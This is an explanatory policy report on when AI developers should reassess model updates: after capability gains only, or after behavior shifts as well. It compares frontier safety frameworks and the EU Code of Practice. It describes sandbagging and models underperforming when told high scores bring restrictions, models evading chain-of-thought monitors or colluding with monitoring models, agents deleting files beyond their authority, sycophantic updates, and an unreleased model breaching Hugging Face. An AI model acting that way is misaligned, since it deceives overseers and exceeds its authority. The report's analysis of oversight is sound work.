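# Capability Changes and Behavior Changes as Grounds for Reassessing AI Model Updates

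## What an update changes and what a reassessment is

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep changing them after release. Between launches of wholly new models, they ship point releases, which are updates to an existing model, usually produced by new training on the same or a similar foundation. Before a major launch, a company developing the most advanced models normally assesses its model for severe risks, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. It does this under a frontier framework, its published policy on severe risks from those models. A point release replaces the assessed model with a slightly different one, so someone has to decide whether the old assessment still holds. Under most frameworks, that depends on whether dangerous capabilities have grown. Some researchers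 and regulators think that changes in how a model behaves should count too.

### How a point release comes about

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer trains a model on vast amounts of text, images and other material to produce a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) says that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training, which covers all training after the base model exists, needs far less computing power, and a developer can repeat it many times on the same base model. It also determines most of the model's style and behavior.

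OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then a mainstay of ChatGPT. The company shipped five major updates to the model in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers began with supervised fine-tuning, training the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, safe, consistent with the company's published description of intended behavior, and liked by users. Engineers give each signal a weight, and the mix of signals and weights shapes the model's final behavior.

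Changing the mix of training signals can reverse which response training favors, as a made-up example shows. A user presents a flawed business plan. Response A points out the flaw and response B praises the plan. The existing signals together score A at 0.8 and B at 0.6, so training pushes the model toward A. The developer then adds a signal based on user approval, which scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.9, and gives it half the total weight. Now A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.75, so training pushes the model toward B, even though the developer kept the old signals and did not intend to reward flattery. OpenAI gave a similar early explanation for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days for sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests). It said that a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with other changes,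 had weakened the signal that held sycophancy in check.

Post-training can change a model's capabilities as well as its behavior. According to Bengio and colleagues, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models. One post-training technique rewards a model only when its proof or program passes a correctness check, and it improves performance in mathematics and coding. So a developer cannot assume that an update left capability unchanged just because the base model stayed the same.

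Some updates change what a product does without changing any of the numbers inside its model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines one or more models with a chat interface, content filters, web access and other software. A developer can change such a system by connecting it to a user's email or by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

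This report uses three terms to distinguish these changes. A capability is what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. A propensity is how often a model behaves in a given way under stated conditions, regardless of its best performance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. An affordance is what the model's surroundings let it do, through tools, internet access or permissions. A change in capability from one version to the next is a capability delta, and a change in propensity is a propensity delta. The table applies the terms to four kinds of behavior, using invented rates.

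| Behavior | Capability | Propensity | Affordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Can tell its guesses from its well-founded answers | States a guess as fact in 4 of 100 ordinary questions | A search tool lets it check a claim |
| Sycophancy | Can find the hole in a business plan | Praises the flawed plan in 30 of 100 conversations | Stored memory of past chats supplies opinions to echo |
| Refusal | Can write working attack code | Declines 98 of 100 requests for it | Access to a live network lets it run the code |
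| Persona | Can write as a stern tutor or a doting friend | Takes a warm, deferential tone in 80 of 100 chats | The system prompt lets a business assign another character |

Persona here means the stable character and tone a model shows in conversation. Romero and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a set of attributes such as a job, a family and a hobby, and treat personality as the deeper traits that influence it.

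The line between capabilities and propensities is less clear than the table makes it look. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives hallucination, the production of false statements as fact, as an example of a propensity. That is fair if the model could have given the right answer or admitted ignorance, but if it could do neither, the fault lies in its capability. Deception also fits both categories. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, lists the ability to deceive as a capability and the tendency to deceive as a propensity.

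Capabilities and propensities also differ in shape. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in psychological testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve and σ a function that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For propensities they multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1:

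σ(a(θ − lower limit)) × σ(a(upper limit − θ))

With a propensity, success is likely only within a range. For example, suppose the choice is between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. Someone too willing to take risks picks the 1% chance and someone too cautious picks the certain $10, so both miss the option with the highest average payoff. Similarly, a model that refuses too little provides attack code, and one that refuses too much won't answer a nurse's question about overdoses. A dangerous capability therefore needs only an upper limit, while a propensity may need a lower limit too.

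### Why the tests differ

A capability test tries to find the most a model can do. Testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, or what it could do with good tools and plenty of time, and a half-hearted test that finds nothing is falsely reassuring. They therefore put effort into elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full capabilities. Developers who sign up to the European Commission's chapter commit to matching the elicitation skills of the attackers in their own risk scenarios. To do this, developers can give the model more computation, better tools and surrounding software, tailored prompts, or extra training for the test.

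The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' practice with that commitment, mentions "pass@5" results in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any one of five tries succeeds. This is sensible for testing whether a model can do a task at all, but when measuring a propensity, one success in five tries is a rate of 20%.

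Rates are meaningful only under stated conditions, and everyday conduct is best measured with the usual system prompt, the usual tools and a realistic mix of requests. Many models will behave badly if a tester presses hard enough. Such elicitation is useful, and the European Commission's chapter applies it to propensities as well, but it shows only that a model can behave badly, not how often users will encounter the behavior. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also object that a single average rate depends on which situations the test contains, and that tests of uneven difficulty confuse propensity with capability.

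Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort the results of both kinds of test. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A model that recognizes a behavior test could likewise behave better during the test than it does with users.

### Reassessments, release gates and triggers

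A full reassessment is a new round of risk identification, testing and a decision whether the risk is acceptable. The version in the European Commission's chapter has four steps:

1. The developer identifies the severe risks that the model could pose and writes scenarios for how each might come about.
2. It analyzes each risk. This means gathering outside information, running evaluations, tracing the path from model to harm, and estimating how probable and how severe the harm would be.
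3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria from its own framework and a safety margin for things like weak elicitation.
4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and goes back to the start.

The developer may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still fits, but reassessment remains slow. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, and in most cases independent outsiders must also test the model.

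A release gate is a narrower check that an update must pass before launch. In spring 2025, for example, OpenAI ran candidate updates to ChatGPT through standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to each candidate, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI ran safety tests too, but it checked for severe harms, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, only in models that might be at the frontier. A small number of users then tried the new version. Only some of these tests could block a launch, and those dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress, but OpenAI has since committed to treating both as grounds to block a launch.

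Staff at a gate compare one candidate with an existing standard and can finish quickly. A reassessment is a review of the reasoning behind that standard: which harms are plausible, how the model could contribute to them, and whether the present safeguards are enough.

A trigger is a condition that requires a developer to reassess a model. It can be a date or an amount of training computation, or it can depend on judgment. Under the European Commission's chapter, developers run light, often automated tests at trigger points they choose, and worrying results can lead to a full assessment. They must also do a full assessment when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for acceptable risk no longer holds. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the assessment before the change goes on the market. The choice of trigger therefore determines whether an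 update waits weeks for a new assessment or is released on the basis of an old one.

### A simple model of expected harm

Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would allow people to lose control of an AI system: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. The same factors yield a rough sum for harm of many kinds:

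**expected harmful events = occasions × probability of attempting × probability of succeeding**

Occasions are the tasks in which the harm could happen, and affordances largely determine how many occasions arise. The probability that the model attempts the harm is a propensity. The probability that an attempt succeeds depends mainly on capability and safeguards. For misuse, an occasion is a harmful request and an attempt is the model's compliance with it.

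Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, handles 10 million tasks a week. In 1 task in 100,000, it attempts a scope violation, which is an action its user or operator did not authorize, such as deleting files outside its project. If half of these 100 attempts succeed, the expected number of harmful events is 50 a week. If an update makes the agent more skillful and raises the success rate to 60%, the expected number rises to 60. If the update instead raises the attempt rate to 5 in 100,000 and the success rate stays at 50%, there are 500 attempts and an expected 250 harmful events a week.

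All these numbers are invented, and different ones would support the opposite conclusion. If the model already succeeds in 50% of its attempts to cause a harm, a gain in skill can at most double that harm, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. But if it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred attempts a week cause harm about once every two years. An update that raises the success rate to 50% then multiplies the harm by 5,000.

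Neither attempt rate in the example would be easy to detect before launch. A test of 1,000 typical tasks would contain no attempts about 99 times in 100 at the lower rate, and 95 times in 100 at the higher one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, then extrapolating from the highest of those probabilities to as many as a thousand times more queries than they tested.

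The model leaves out severity, so a lost folder and a crippled hospital network each count as one event. It also treats its terms as independent, which they probably are not. A company is likely to give a more capable agent more tasks and wider permissions, which increases the number of occasions. Greater capability may also increase propensity. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback they receive.

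People disagree about which of these changes should require a developer to carry out a full reassessment. Some think only a rise in dangerous capability should, because a model without the necessary skill cannot cause a catastrophe however it behaves, and a full reassessment takes too many resources to justify for changes in behavior alone. Others think a marked shift in behavior should also require one, because new post-training could multiply the rate of harmful attempts while capability scores stay flat. A third view is that the type of review should depend on the change, with a release gate for shifts in behavior, a check of permissions and safeguards when an agent gains new tools, and a full reassessment when dangerous capability grows.

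## The case for reassessing only when dangerous capability rises

OpenAI, Google and Meta have built their frontier frameworks around dangerous capability, and Anthropic did the same until 2026. The wording of these policies determines whether a developer reassesses an update that changes a model's behavior but not its capabilities.

### What obliges a developer to assess again

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the acceleration of AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat comparable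 to the most dangerous biological agents.

OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks of that threshold. A Safeguards Report describes the protections around a model and the evidence that they work. The company gives four examples of deployments that qualify:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
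- any AI agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only its own staff use
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), if the change means that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply
- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

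A footnote adds that a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases. By default, then, most point releases get no new assessment. OpenAI could only discover an unexpected jump in capability by testing the update, so the rule seems to depend on lighter, routine tests.

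The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its reports on a model if post-training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase risk. These conditions would cover affordances as well as capabilities, but not a change in behavior alone.

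Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has a similar rule. Google assesses a new frontier model for its first external deployment. It assesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", because such a change may alter the risks or undermine the case for accepting them. Staff check for such changes with automated benchmarks and other evaluations, for instance at the end of a post-training run. These evaluations include tests of model behavior, but Google does not list a change in behavior as a reason for a new risk assessment. Version 3.1 of the framework kept capability as the criterion and added what Google calls tracked capability levels.

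Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in October 2024 and since replaced, set numerical thresholds for reassessment. Staff checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if tests in risky areas showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. It also qualified once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated. The six-month rule could apply without any measured jump, but it was meant to catch capability gains that the tests might have missed.

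Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then classifies models by how much they would help someone cause one. OpenAI credits the framework as a partial source for its own criteria, which helps explain why the two policies are similar.

The table applies the OpenAI and Google texts, read literally, to five invented updates.

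| Update | OpenAI's framework | Google's framework |
|---|---|---|
| New training makes a model much better at finding software flaws | New tests if the jump brings a threshold within plausible reach | New assessment |
| A new personality flatters users more, and capability scores stay flat | No new tests | No new assessment |
| A model below every threshold refuses fewer requests for attack code | No new tests | No new assessment |
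| A model above a threshold refuses fewer such requests | Unclear | No new assessment under the rule on later versions, though Google may revise its case for the safeguards |
| An agent gains major new tools, and its model stays the same | New tests if the existing reports no longer fit | Unclear, since the rule mentions only the model's capabilities and performance |

OpenAI's framework doesn't clearly cover the fourth update. On a narrow reading, the update falls outside the framework because the model has already passed the threshold and has a Safeguards Report. On a broader reading, the old report no longer addresses the risk because it relied on refusals that the update has weakened. OpenAI also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but that promise doesn't oblige anyone to look for such evidence before each launch.

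### Why capability comes first

Google sets its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, by tracing the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities it would need to cause that harm. If a model has reached none of these levels, Google deems the risk of severe harm acceptable, because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to such harm. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the model is honest, obedient or pleasant, because its capabilities limit how much harm it can do, and good behavior can only reduce the harm below that limit.

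The earlier sum for expected harm shows how this works. The probability of attempting can't exceed 1, so

**expected harmful events ≤ occasions × probability of succeeding**

Suppose that 1,000 people a year ask a model to help them make a biological weapon, and that even its full cooperation would give each of them only a 1 in 10 million chance of success that they did not have before. The ceiling is then 0.0001 additional attacks a year, or one in 10,000 years. The model could refuse 98% of these requests or none of them, and the ceiling would stay the same. An update that changed the refusal rate would therefore be a poor use of a bioweapons expert's time. (The numbers are invented, as are those in the later examples.)

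When the concern is misuse, it is reasonable to assume that a model will attempt every harmful task, because some people want it to misbehave and will keep trying to make it do so. They can use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. If they can fine-tune the model, they may be able to train the refusals away. Google gives a similar reason for protecting model weights: whoever obtains them may be able to remove any safeguards the developer trained into the model. Someone who steals the weights also gets the model's capabilities.

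OpenAI follows the same logic when it tests for dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, making a separate variant if necessary. Such a test should give the same result before and after an update that changes only refusals. Critics see this as a blind spot, but supporters of the capability-only view think a test for catastrophic misuse should work this way, since a developer shouldn't rely on refusals that an attacker can remove.

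Inability can also protect against a misaligned model, one whose goals or conduct depart from what its developers intended. OpenAI lists several arguments that a developer could make to show that such a model will not cause severe harm, including that the model can't carry out the necessary tasks on its own. A developer making this argument doesn't have to establish what the model is inclined to do, which is useful because good conduct in tests might not carry over to new situations. A model that can't plan and execute a long cyberattack can't do so in any situation. In April 2025, OpenAI said that its models' limitations in the areas it tracked had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

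The argument depends on the quality of the capability tests, which can miss skills that better elicitation would reveal. Both companies allow for this. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google sets alert thresholds that should be reached before a model gets to a critical level, and may lower them if progress shrinks the safety buffer.

Another argument for capability thresholds is that developers can describe them in advance. For example, a model meets OpenAI's High threshold for AI research if its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving each OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Staff can forecast when a model might reach that threshold, build tests for it and start work on safeguards early. Specifying in advance what rate of flattery or evasiveness should halt a launch is harder. But the triggers for reassessing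 updates are less precise than the thresholds. Neither OpenAI nor Google quantifies terms like "significant", "meaningful" and "material", so someone still has to judge whether an update qualifies. Defenders can reply that Anthropic's version 2 shows that triggers can be numerical, and that judging the size of a capability gain is still easier than judging a change in character.

The last argument is that few people are qualified to evaluate models in depth. OpenAI starts with automated tests, which can keep up with frequent releases, and supplements them with what it calls deep dives, which may involve human experts, independent evaluators or laboratory studies. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year. If each had needed the 20 business days that the European Commission's chapter suggests for most evaluations, testing them one after another would have taken 100 business days. Supporters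 of the capability-only view would rather have experts study the one model in ten that might help someone cause a pandemic than the nine that have become more talkative.

To decide which capabilities deserve such attention, OpenAI uses five criteria:

1. There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
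3. The harm would be severe by the framework's definition.
4. The outcome is new, in that people could not already bring it about in the same way with the tools of, say, 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

These criteria exclude many risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI had concluded that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with them through usage policies, its published rules for model behavior, and investigations of misuse. A flattering personality would presumably not meet the criteria either, since a developer can withdraw it. Google, by contrast, has kept a threshold for harmful manipulation, though it calls it exploratory.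 So even developers who agree on using capability triggers disagree about which capabilities should count.

### Misalignment as a question of capability

Google and OpenAI treat much of the risk that an AI system might deceive or resist its developers as a question of capability, although it sounds like a matter of propensity. They ask what a model would have to be able to do to get away with it.

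Google describes two levels of instrumental reasoning, which is roughly the ability to work out what would serve a goal. The levels depend on situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant facts about the model's setting, and stealth, the ability to get around oversight. At level 1, a model has enough of both that, without additional safeguards, Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. One possible response is to have an automated monitor read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. At level 2, Google can't detect or rule out the danger even with such monitoring, and it has not yet worked out how to respond to such a model.

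OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes a similar approach. It defines loss of control partly by conduct, such as evading the developer's controls or acting autonomously in ways that would amount to extortion or theft if a person did them. But its three risk tiers for loss of control mostly describe abilities. A tier 1 model can reliably complete complex multi-step tasks and behaves deceptively only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A tier 2 model works at about the level of a human expert and can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring. A tier 3 model surpasses the best human experts at most complex projects and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping control.

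One of OpenAI's examples for tier 2 is a model that can hide vulnerabilities in software well enough to survive expert review. A tester could check for this by telling the model to plant a flaw in a program and then asking experts to find it. If the experts failed, the tester would know that the model can sabotage software undetected, but not whether it ever does so without being asked.

There is good reason to ask about ability first, because a developer can watch and correct a model that can't hide what it is doing. Once the model can hide, its apparent good conduct is much weaker evidence of its real tendencies. A stealth threshold therefore marks roughly the point at which behavior tests stop being trustworthy. It is less useful for comparing two versions of a model that are equally stealthy. Even if one version attempts sabotage five times as often as the other, the change from one to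 the other would not trigger a reassessment.

Google does not rely heavily on its misalignment levels. It calls them illustrative, sets no acceptable-risk criteria for them, and leaves misalignment out of the areas its main risk assessment process covers. OpenAI likewise describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except for those that concern AI improving itself.

Propensity does appear in the frameworks, but usually after capability. OpenAI is researching two problems that it defines by both "ability and propensity". One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use. The other is undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving its overseers or colluding with the models that monitor it. If a model shows signs of undermining safeguards, OpenAI requires the model's safety case to withstand the problem, but only if the model already has High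 or Critical capability in one of the three main areas. Google, too, considers a model's propensities when judging whether safeguards are adequate for a model that can greatly accelerate AI research.

### After a model passes the threshold

The argument that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous holds only until it can. OpenAI has already reached that point in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, it announced on September 1, 2026 that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Inability is therefore no longer a reason to consider Astra's successors safe from cyber misuse.

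In the bioweapons example, suppose that training has raised the model's contribution to each person's chance of success from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. The ceiling is now one additional attack a year. If the model refuses 98% of the 1,000 requests and the people it refuses give up, the expected number of additional attacks is 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years. If an update lowers the refusal rate to 90% without changing the model's capability, the expected number rises fivefold to 0.1 a year, or one in 10 years.

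Defenders can reply that thresholds exist to mark this transition. A developer can rely on the model's lack of dangerous capability until the model crosses the threshold, after which the developer must show that its safeguards work. Defenders could add that the example overstates the importance of refusals. Determined attackers do not give up after one refusal, so a model's refusal rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how well it resists them. OpenAI instead considers how many resources expert testers need to break through its safeguards, and it can combine refusals with user monitoring and access limits.

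This reply works better for some safeguards than for others. If the safety argument rests on vetting customers or keeping an agent off the internet, a change in the model's behavior may leave it mostly intact. But OpenAI also accepts arguments that the model refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks, reliably follows instructions, or applies human values in new situations. Ordinary post-training can change any of these. An update that makes a model easier to jailbreak weakens the argument that it refuses harmful requests, even if the model learns nothing new about weapons or software. For a model above a capability threshold, a capability-only trigger is therefore sound only if the safeguards don't depend on the model's behavior, or if the developer checks that behavior again with each update.

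It is unclear how thorough such a check should be. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch criticized OpenAI's standard for High capability, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and pointed out that this phrase would fit any level of dangerous capability equally well. With such a flexible standard, a developer could decide that a modest drop in refusals still leaves the risk sufficiently small, and an outsider would struggle to show otherwise.

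### When nobody is trying to cause harm

The worst-case argument suits misuse because an attacker searches for the worst thing a model can be made to do. When an agent exceeds its authority during ordinary work, nobody is searching for the worst case, so the harm depends on how often the agent does this on its own.

In the earlier example of an agent with 10 million tasks a week, more frequent unauthorized attempts raised the expected harm from 50 events a week to 250. Half of all attempts succeed, so an attempt on every task would cause 5 million harmful events a week. This upper limit depends only on capability and is the same before and after the update, so it can't help anyone choose between the two versions. Almost any useful coding agent can delete a folder, and testing for that ability won't distinguish a good update from a bad one.

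Defenders can answer that frontier frameworks aren't meant to prevent harms like deleted folders. Google says that its framework complements other safety practices, which deal with other risks, and OpenAI says the same of harms below its severity bar. On this view, a release gate is the right place to catch a careless agent. A model's capability ceiling is still informative about catastrophic acts, since an agent that can't break into a hardened network won't do so by accident. This reply is strong for models with modest skills but weaker for a model like Astra, which has the skills to cause severe harm. For such a model, the remaining uncertainty is largely about what it will attempt and what will stop it.

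A more ambitious reply extends the worst-case method to agents. The developer assumes that the model will misbehave, instead of estimating how often, and builds controls to catch it. OpenAI suggests that expert testers could train an agent to be as adversarial as they like, or play the agent themselves, and then check that monitoring detects nearly all of its harmful actions. The reasoning is that controls that can hold a model trying to escape can also hold one whose character has shifted slightly after an update.

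This would make propensity much less important, but it would still matter unless monitoring caught every harmful attempt. If a monitor catches 99% of them, an agent that makes 100 attempts a week gets one past it, and an agent that makes 500 gets five past it. Monitoring must also cover every place where the agent operates, which OpenAI's experience suggests is difficult. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said that it had expanded its monitoring coverage, which implies that there had been gaps.

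### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

The Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra came within weeks of each other, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it assessed model behavior in smaller runs and gathered more evidence of alignment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates to 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds.

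OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November 2026. When it classified Astra in September, the company still referred to its April 2025 framework, so the capability trigger in that framework remains its latest known rule for updates. In October it revised its Model Spec, which, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, describes how the company wants its models to behave. The revision does not settle when a change in behavior requires a new assessment.

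In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. Under a rule like that, the training run itself would trigger reassessment, whether or not tests had shown a gain in capability. The rule might not cover a routine personality update, however, since that would depend largely on which runs count as frontier.

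On November 30, OpenAI returned to capability thresholds, calling for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each successive one, according to RBC-Ukraine's Ukrainian-language news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would first have to show that they can monitor their systems' behavior well enough. Capability would still determine when a developer has to stop and demonstrate its safeguards, but part of that demonstration would concern behavior.

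## The case for reassessing when behavior shifts as well

A developer that watches only capability thresholds will notice when a model becomes dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, but it can miss an update that weakens those safeguards. Some researchers and regulators therefore treat a marked change in behavior as another ground for reassessment. The clearest rule of this kind is in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter contains the four-step reassessment. American state laws mostly let developers decide whether a change in behavior calls for reassessment.

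### Why a safety assessment depends on behavior

In the earlier model, more frequent attempts multiply expected harm even if capability scores stay flat. Post-training can change the attempt rate directly, sometimes on purpose. A team that rewards an agent for finishing tasks without asking permission intends to change its behavior. The side effects are harder to foresee, because a model doesn't store its good habits separately from its skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* makes this point about models that would keep learning from their users after release, using an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, has limited ability to help exploit known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. If CodeBot then changes, those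 findings may no longer describe it.

Two of those findings concern behavior, so a developer that retested only CodeBot's skill at exploiting vulnerabilities would not learn whether it still refused to write malware or still wrote secure code. Ordinary point releases create the same problem, but it is easier to handle because the developer decides when the model changes and can test the new version first.

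In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, distinguishes the two kinds of change. He writes that learning after release could give a model new abilities, such as conducting a cyberattack, or could change its propensities within its existing capabilities, for example by bringing back a bias that the developer had removed. He warns that rules tying safety to a model's capabilities when it first goes on sale might not address such changes. This supports the premise of a behavioral trigger more than the trigger itself. Wilf-Townsend was discussing a technology that no AI company had yet built into a general-purpose model, and he also worries that continuously monitoring individual users' models would invade their privacy.

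A stronger argument starts from the developer's reasons for calling a model safe. Suppose a company accepts the risks of an agent for three reasons: the agent asks for approval before it deletes or sends anything, a monitor catches most unauthorized actions, and the company vets its customers. An update then makes the agent push harder to finish tasks and ask for approval less often. The first reason no longer holds. The second is in doubt because the company tested the monitor on the old agent's unauthorized actions, and the new agent's may be different. The company has lost much of its basis for believing that the agent is safe, even though nobody has shown that the new version is dangerous.

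This argument doesn't require anyone to estimate how much harm the update will do, and it limits which changes matter. If the agent only became chattier, all three reasons would still hold and the company would have nothing to reassess.

### How reach multiplies a small shift

Popular models take part in so many conversations that a slight change in behavior can affect a great many people. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 500 million conversations a week, and in 50,000 of them (1 in 10,000) the user is thinking of giving up a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor. If an update raises the share of these conversations in which the model encourages the idea from 1% to 3%, the weekly number rises from 500 to 1,500. The model needs no new capability for this to happen. A tester who tried 100 such conversations would expect one bad answer before the update and three after.

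*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article by the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, repeats CNN's account of a user who told ChatGPT about stopping medication. The model replied that it was proud of the user. The article also points out that updates reach people through products that other companies have built on a model. A startup could test its mental-health assistant carefully and then find it giving different advice after a change that the startup did not make. The article compares this with the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million computers.

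Defenders of capability triggers can rightly object that reach multiplies everything a model does, including harmless changes of tone, so it can't show which changes deserve attention. Anyone who relies on reach must therefore also say how bad each event is. Defenders can add, less convincingly, that a thousand pieces of bad medical advice, however serious, are not a pandemic, and that a developer can withdraw a bad update. Withdrawing an update prevents further harm, but the developer has to notice the problem first, and withdrawal does nothing for people who have already stopped taking their medicine. Still, the argument from reach establishes only that someone should check an update's behavior before launch, not that the check should be a full reassessment.

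### What the EU's Code requires

Under the European Commission's chapter, a developer must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the market and give it to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models. The report must explain why the model's systemic risks (roughly, the large-scale risks that come with the most advanced models) are acceptable. Measure 7.2 also requires the developer to state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. A developer whose justification relies on its agent asking for permission should therefore include the agent ceasing to ask among those conditions.

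Measure 7.6 contains the rule, mentioned earlier, that a developer must reassess a model when its case for acceptable risk no longer holds, and must finish before it releases a deliberate change. The developer must update the Model Report as well. The measure gives five examples of grounds for believing that something has "materially undermined" the case:

- One of the conditions that the developer wrote down has come about.
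- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computation at the time of use.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or developers have built it into different systems.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments, such as better testing methods, suggest that the old assessment is materially inaccurate.

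The second example is a fully behavioral trigger, since a change in propensity can be enough to prompt reassessment even if capability stays the same. Ordinary post-training is one of the listed causes.

Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, based on a full assessment. They can skip this report by showing that the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last one. The drafters left the word "materially" out of this exception, so a developer that makes a model slightly more deferential in each of several updates would still have to account for the total change, even if no single update was material. Other exceptions leave gaps, because a developer can also skip the report if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if it can show that the current model is similarly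 safe to one it has already assessed.

Appendix 1.3.2 lists ten propensities that developers must consider as possible sources of systemic risk:
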